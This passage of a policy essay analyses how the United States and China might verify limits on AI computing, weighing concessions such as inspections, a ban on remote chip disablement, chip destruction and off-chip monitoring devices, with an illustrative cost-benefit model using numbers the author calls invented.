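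Beijing prefers the kind of institution that Kratsios rejects. In September, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough for global AI governance. He said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but would keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In November, his colleague Mao Ning responded to an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to ideological lines and closed, exclusive circles, according to 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). A joint commission of the two governments, with hired laboratories and no power to make rules, may be the most that both could accept.

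None of these Chinese statements mentions verification. The closest guide is Foreign Minister Wang Yi's explanation of "respect, fairness and reciprocity", a formula both governments adopted in September. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he defined respect as including sovereignty and each side's core interests. Fairness meant not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and reciprocity meant that neither country stood above the other. A mechanism whose keys all belonged to an American company would be hard to reconcile with that definition of reciprocity. Wang also asked Washington to treat Chinese companies fairly, which in practice includes chip exports.

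In other fields, both governments have supported or opposed verification according to their interests, so Beijing doesn't seem to oppose it on principle. China has long called for a legally binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, a proposal that the United States rejected in 2001. But when China and Russia proposed a treaty against weapons in space, they left verification for a possible later protocol, and Washington criticised the omission.

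### A test of acceptance

A government deciding whether to accept a mechanism could use a simple test:

*qB* > *L* + *D* + *R*

*B* is what the rival's restraint would be worth if it were certain, and *q* is how much the mechanism raises the probability of that restraint. *L* is the expected loss from leaks, the chance of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. *D* is the expected loss from disablement, calculated the same way, and *R* is what the government loses by restraining itself. Even if the inequality holds, the government should refuse the mechanism if a check with lower expected losses would work as well.

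The numbers in this example are invented, and the points are an arbitrary unit. Suppose each government would value guaranteed restraint by the other at 100 points, and the only verification mechanism on offer is Nvidia's.

- Beijing puts little faith in Nvidia's signature, so *q* is 0.2 and the value is 20. It sees a 20 percent chance of a leak costing 50, and a 5 percent chance of a shutdown costing 400. Its own restraint costs 30. The balance is 20 − 10 − 20 − 30 = −40.
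- Washington trusts Nvidia more but knows that much of China's computing doesn't use American chips, so *q* is 0.25. Leaks cost it 4, it has no fear of a shutdown, and holding back its stronger industry costs 50. The balance is 25 − 4 − 0 − 50 = −29.

Both refuse. The table gives the effect of each concession, with a plus sign where it improves a government's balance.

| Concession | Effect for Beijing | Effect for Washington |
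| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal inspection of American data centres | Value of restraint, +40 | Leaks, −8 |
| Binding ban on remote disablement | Disablement, +16 | Value of restraint, −5 |
| Access to designs | Leaks, +5 | Leaks, −3 |
| Legal wall around treaty data | Leaks, +2 | Own restraint, −2 |
| Assured supply of chips | Own restraint, +10 | Own restraint, −8 |
| Declared Chinese data centres | Leaks, −3 | Value of restraint, +20 |
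| Foreign inspectors in China | Leaks, −8 | Value of restraint, +20 |
| Monitored Chinese-made chips | Leaks, −4 | Value of restraint, +20 |
| Balance after all eight | 18 | 5 |

The ban on disablement lowers the value for Washington because it could no longer stop a violation it had detected. The legal wall and the assured supply of chips count as restraint because both would oblige Washington to hold back its export controls. If the parties dropped assured supply, Beijing's balance would be 8 and Washington's 13, so in this example they could still reach an agreement.

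A mechanism can satisfy the inequality and still be worse for Beijing than an alternative. Suppose off-chip devices would give Beijing a value of 55, with losses of 12 from leaks, 1 from disablement and 30 from its own restraint. The balance is 12, compared with 8 for the vendor-built mechanism, so Beijing should refuse the vendor-built mechanism and ask for the off-chip devices. If Beijing stopped treating every American feature as hostile, none of the numbers in the table would have to change, but negotiators would have more mechanisms to compare.

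The result is very sensitive to small probabilities of a disaster. The +16 for the ban assumes that it cuts Beijing's estimate of the chance of a shutdown through a hidden switch from 5 percent to 1 percent. If that estimate fell only to 4 percent, Beijing's balance without assured supply would drop from 8 to −4. Diplomatic assurances can't settle whether the chance is 1 or 4 percent, so a ban would need some physical support.

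*B* is the hardest term to estimate for the real governments. Some evidence suggests that Beijing would value American restraint. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether Washington regulates its most advanced models enough. But neither government has proposed a mutual limit, and Bessent told CNBC that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An official who agrees with him will put *R* very high, and if *B* is also small, no chip design can make the agreement worthwhile.

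### What Washington would have to give

The legal wall is a rule that American agencies may use treaty data only to check the treaty. Without it, China would have trouble making an honest declaration, because many of the American-made chips in mainland China were smuggled and declaring them would give American investigators leads. The problem is growing, because the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Export enforcers and prosecutors would resist the wall, as would the House Select Committee on China, which wants more enforcement.

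A later Congress could remove the protection. American law once barred the government from using census answers against the people who gave them, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942, and the Census Bureau helped the authorities locate Japanese Americans. A joint commission could reduce the danger by keeping the detailed records itself and giving Washington only its findings, though American officials would still know which sites it had visited.

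A binding ban on remote disablement would go further than the Chip Security Act, which only avoids requiring a kill switch. Washington would promise not to order a kill switch, use one, or stop covered chips from working by withholding certificates. Members of Congress who want to disable smuggled chips would object, as would supporters of a strict treaty who think reports alone are too slow. A later government could repeal the promise, but it would have more trouble adding a switch to chips already in China if Chinese engineers had to approve every firmware update.

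Giving China access to chip designs would be a permanent concession, because its engineers would keep what they learned. Nvidia would resist, with support from members of Congress who fear helping Chinese chipmakers or hackers. A later administration could close the reading room and stop sharing new designs, but the old ones would stay useful for as long as those chips were in service. Washington would therefore probably share only the designs of the security circuits and ask for an equally permanent concession in return.

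Equal inspection of American data centres would be the most valuable concession to Beijing in the invented example, and I suspect in reality too. Congress would have to pass a law to admit inspectors, as it did for chemical plants in 1998. That law also provided for search warrants in case an owner refused entry. AI companies would worry about their models, cloud companies about their customers' privacy, and the Pentagon about any classified work in the same buildings. Kratsios's objection to outside control would also apply. Washington could end the inspections in a day by refusing entry, which makes the concession easier to defend at home but means Beijing would value it less.

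An assured supply of chips is the easiest promise to break. American policy has changed direction repeatedly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration wrote a broad rule restricting access to chips, and that Trump scrapped it in May 2025 and later relaxed controls on the H200, while Congress pushed for tighter ones. Chinese chipmakers might also oppose a large supply of foreign chips. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was building its own industry, though Nvidia had just reported substantial licensed sales there. A promise of future shipments would probably win less from Beijing than Washington expected, unless the chips arrived before Beijing had to meet its own commitments.

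Experts disagree on whether Washington should offer chips. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory, a news site. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls for the Biden administration, wants tighter controls alongside the talks, and thinks Beijing sees American interest in a dialogue as a chance to extract concessions. The AI company Anthropic also favours tighter controls, arguing that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models with less testing. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, replies that treating Chinese progress as illegitimate will make technical talks harder.

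McGuire and Anthropic have a point about the race, but tighter controls also reduce the share of Chinese computing that a vendor-built mechanism can monitor. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators predict more curbs will push companies towards self-sufficiency. A Huawei cluster that replaces an Nvidia one lacks Nvidia's attestation. Washington therefore faces a trade-off between withholding chips as leverage and having American features report from inside Chinese data centres.

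### What Beijing would have to give

Beijing would have to start by declaring its large data centres and the number and type of chips in each. Its military would resist, and so might companies that bought smuggled chips. *The Closing Window* warns that governments may be unwilling to include chips in sensitive military data centres, but would still have to convince their rivals that these sites don't hold large amounts of uncounted computing power. The Pentagon would have the same objection. Both militaries might accept a limited visit that checked only whether a building had enough power and cooling for a large cluster.

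China could refuse to update its declaration, but it couldn't take the declaration back once Washington had it. Without updates, the list would be a poor guide to the chips in the buildings within a year or two, but it would still show where the buildings were. An American government that broke the legal wall could cause lasting harm with even an old list, so Beijing would have good reason to insist on that wall before declaring anything.

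The Ministry of State Security would find foreign inspectors harder to accept than would diplomats who have worked with chemical weapons inspectors for decades. Even if Beijing agreed to inspections, it could withdraw its consent at any time, possibly over something unrelated to AI. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington would therefore want the agreement to treat any long interruption of inspections as a violation, whatever the reason. That rule would also put the United States in violation if a long federal government shutdown left no one to escort Chinese inspectors.

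Monitoring Chinese-made chips would affect Huawei most. It would have to disclose details of its security circuits, accept foreign devices in its data centres, or both, while still on an American blacklist. Its rivals might object less to monitoring if Huawei's customers came under the same rules as theirs. Gateways and power meters would require much less from Huawei than new on-chip features, but a later Chinese government could disconnect them within hours. Circuits inside the chips would stay in place, although firmware could stop them from reporting.

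Finally, Beijing would have to stop treating every American feature as hostile. It could promise that if the Cyberspace Administration suspected a treaty device, the regulator would give its evidence to the joint commission and allow time for tests before ordering companies to remove the device. Beijing can't promise to trust a device before anyone has examined it, and nobody should ask it to. The regulator would resist giving up its freedom to act alone, and Chinese chipmakers profit from suspicion of Nvidia. A later government could also abandon the procedure with one press statement. Washington would have to accept the same procedure for Chinese devices, a considerable change from its ban on Chinese hardware in connected cars.

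Because a government can easily reverse a promise but not a disclosure, the parties could reduce the risk by exchanging like for like. China might hand over its list of data centres on the day that Washington opened the security designs, and inspections could begin in both countries in the same week. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, but even that might not bind a later president, since presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Beijing would remember that Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

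### Limits, crisis management or technical exchange

Before the September summit, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) compared three levels of ambition for the dialogue. McGuire is the most ambitious and wants safety agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Triolo doesn't expect arms control, but thinks the two governments could set up a crisis mechanism, with red lines for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even this too much for the next phase. They recommend that technical experts regularly share their methods for assessing and reducing risks, with neither side's actions depending on the other's.

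One argument is that the talks can survive a year of poor relations if each government tests its models for its own reasons. If one tests only because the other promises to, every disagreement about compliance threatens the testing. An example is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, in which each leader affirmed a policy that didn't depend on the other's. It also matters whom each government sends to the talks. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade.

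Events since July support parts of both Triolo's view and theirs. The governments agreed on an incident channel, so they wanted more than an exchange of methods. But the channel has no published red lines, and the November understanding on military AI looks much like the 2024 nuclear statement. Nothing the governments have published comes close to McGuire's constraints. His proposal also seems lopsided by Wang's definition of reciprocity, since it would combine limits on China with export controls meant to widen the American lead.

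Godek and Elmgren make a more detailed case for crisis management in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a standing forum that applies lessons from the two militaries' talks on maritime safety. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The precedent is a little less encouraging than this suggests, because Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI forum would be of limited use in a political crisis if it were suspended in the same way.

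People who want negotiated limits can reply that waiting is risky. According to *The Closing Window*, nobody could reliably verify that a government had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, and a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. If the two governments spend five years building confidence and someone trains such a model in the third year, inspectors will have to watch a vast number of small machines instead of a few large sites. The sooner people expect such a model, the stronger this objection is.

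Technical exchange could still prepare for limits without committing anyone to them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 capping the size of underground nuclear tests, but it entered into force only in 1990, after a joint experiment in 1988, when each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. Chinese and American engineers could similarly spend a year trying to defeat a monitoring gateway in a data centre that ran only public models. This would need no declaration, no change to export controls and no agreement on red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander don't include such a project in the exchange they propose, but the project would fit their rule that the talks should deal with technical problems.

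### Destroying chips or switching them off

If the two governments can't agree on how to monitor chips, each could instead destroy a share of its stock while the other's inspectors watched. Before each chip was destroyed, the inspectors would run a few calculations on it to check that it was real, because a dummy can't match a real chip's speed. They wouldn't need Nvidia's signature, and the host wouldn't have to reveal any models or data. This method crudely passes all four tests, but the host permanently loses the chips it destroys.

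The United States has about 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China about 2 million. At $30,000 each, destroying a tenth of them would cost the United States about $43 billion and China about $6 billion. These figures are probably too high, because newer chips provide more computing for the same money.

The two governments would also disagree over how much each should cut. If each destroyed a tenth of its stock, the United States would still have about seven times as much computing as China, and Beijing might call this the "unilateral absolute advantage" that Wang ruled out. If both accepted a ceiling of 1.8 million, China would lose a tenth of its stock and the United States nearly nine-tenths. Beijing has refused to join Washington and Moscow in nuclear reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and it would also be the smaller power in AI computing.

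An inaccurate count matters little for small cuts but a great deal for deep ones. Suppose a government has 100 chips but declares only 95. If it destroys a tenth of the declared chips, it keeps 90.5 instead of the permitted 90. If it destroys nine-tenths, it keeps 14.5 instead of 10, or 45 percent more than it should. Public estimates of China's stock are much less accurate than this, since the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is about seven times the bottom.

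New chips and better software would also undo the cuts. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei could replace a tenth of China's stock in less than three months, so an agreement would have to cap production too. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates, better software would make up for the loss of half the chips in about two to seven and a half months.

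Powering down is a smaller concession because the owner keeps the hardware. Inspectors would disconnect the power cables, seal the racks and return at intervals to check the seals. Assuming an H100-equivalent rents for $2 an hour, keeping a tenth of each country's stock idle for a year would forgo about $25 billion in rental income in the United States and $3.5 billion in China. A host that wanted to break the agreement could cut the seals and restart the hardware within hours or days, although a camera or the next inspection would reveal it.

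Both methods are best suited to an emergency. If a serious incident convinced the two governments to halt large training runs, they could switch off the relevant clusters in days, long before any new monitoring device was ready. The halt would become more expensive every month, which would give both governments a reason to finish developing a less expensive way of checking. Neither method shows what the remaining chips are doing, so an agreement that permitted chatbots but banned certain training runs would still need a monitoring device.

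### Three packages against the four tests

Negotiators who wanted a monitor could combine the mechanisms in three main ways. They could rely on vendor features alone. They could keep on-chip features but add joint control, which would include Chinese approval of firmware, shared inspection, and either paired processors or an equivalent standard on Chinese-made chips. Or they could use only off-chip devices, such as gateways, power meters and a replay facility on neutral ground.

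| Test | Vendor features alone | Vendor features with joint control | Off-chip devices only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It cannot disable | Fails. An American company signs the firmware and can revoke certificates | Passes if China approves updates and a mismatch between processors only raises an alert | Passes for the chips. A faulty gateway could interrupt traffic, so the host needs a bypass that inspectors can see |
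| It reveals little | Uncertain. Reports are short, but signatures could hide messages | Better, if the host helps to produce the signatures | Mostly passes. The verifier gets hashes and traffic volumes, but inspectors enter the site and models enter the replay facility |
| The host can inspect it | Fails while designs and firmware are closed | Partly passes. Engineers can study the security circuits but can't fully check a modern chip | Comes closest to passing, because the trusted parts can be few and simple |
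| It binds both sides | Fails. All the keys are American, and Chinese-made chips don't report | Passes on paper, but only as new chips replace old ones | Passes. The same devices work with Nvidia and Huawei chips |

Vendor features alone would require Washington to concede almost nothing, which is a large part of their appeal in Congress. They would also be the quickest to install on American chips. But they would require Beijing to trust an American company's closed firmware, the concession it has least reason to make, and would give it very little assurance about American data centres. Washington would not get much either, since most of the computing in mainland China might never be reported.

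Joint control could eventually produce the most informative checks, but it would need nearly every concession on both lists, including access to Nvidia's designs and an exemption for work with Huawei. Based on Scher and Thiergart's estimates, the new chips would not be in general use before 2029. Before then, at least one American election could change the government that made the promises.

The off-chip package requires fewer political concessions. Nvidia could keep its design files, Washington would not have to promise any chips, and Beijing could continue to distrust American features. Both governments would still have to declare data centres and admit inspectors, and China would still want the legal wall. The devices would not make existing Nvidia chips safer for their Chinese owners, because the chips would still run closed firmware behind the gateway. A ban on remote disablement would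 therefore be worth having here too. The main uncertainty is technical, because the gateway is still unproven at full scale.
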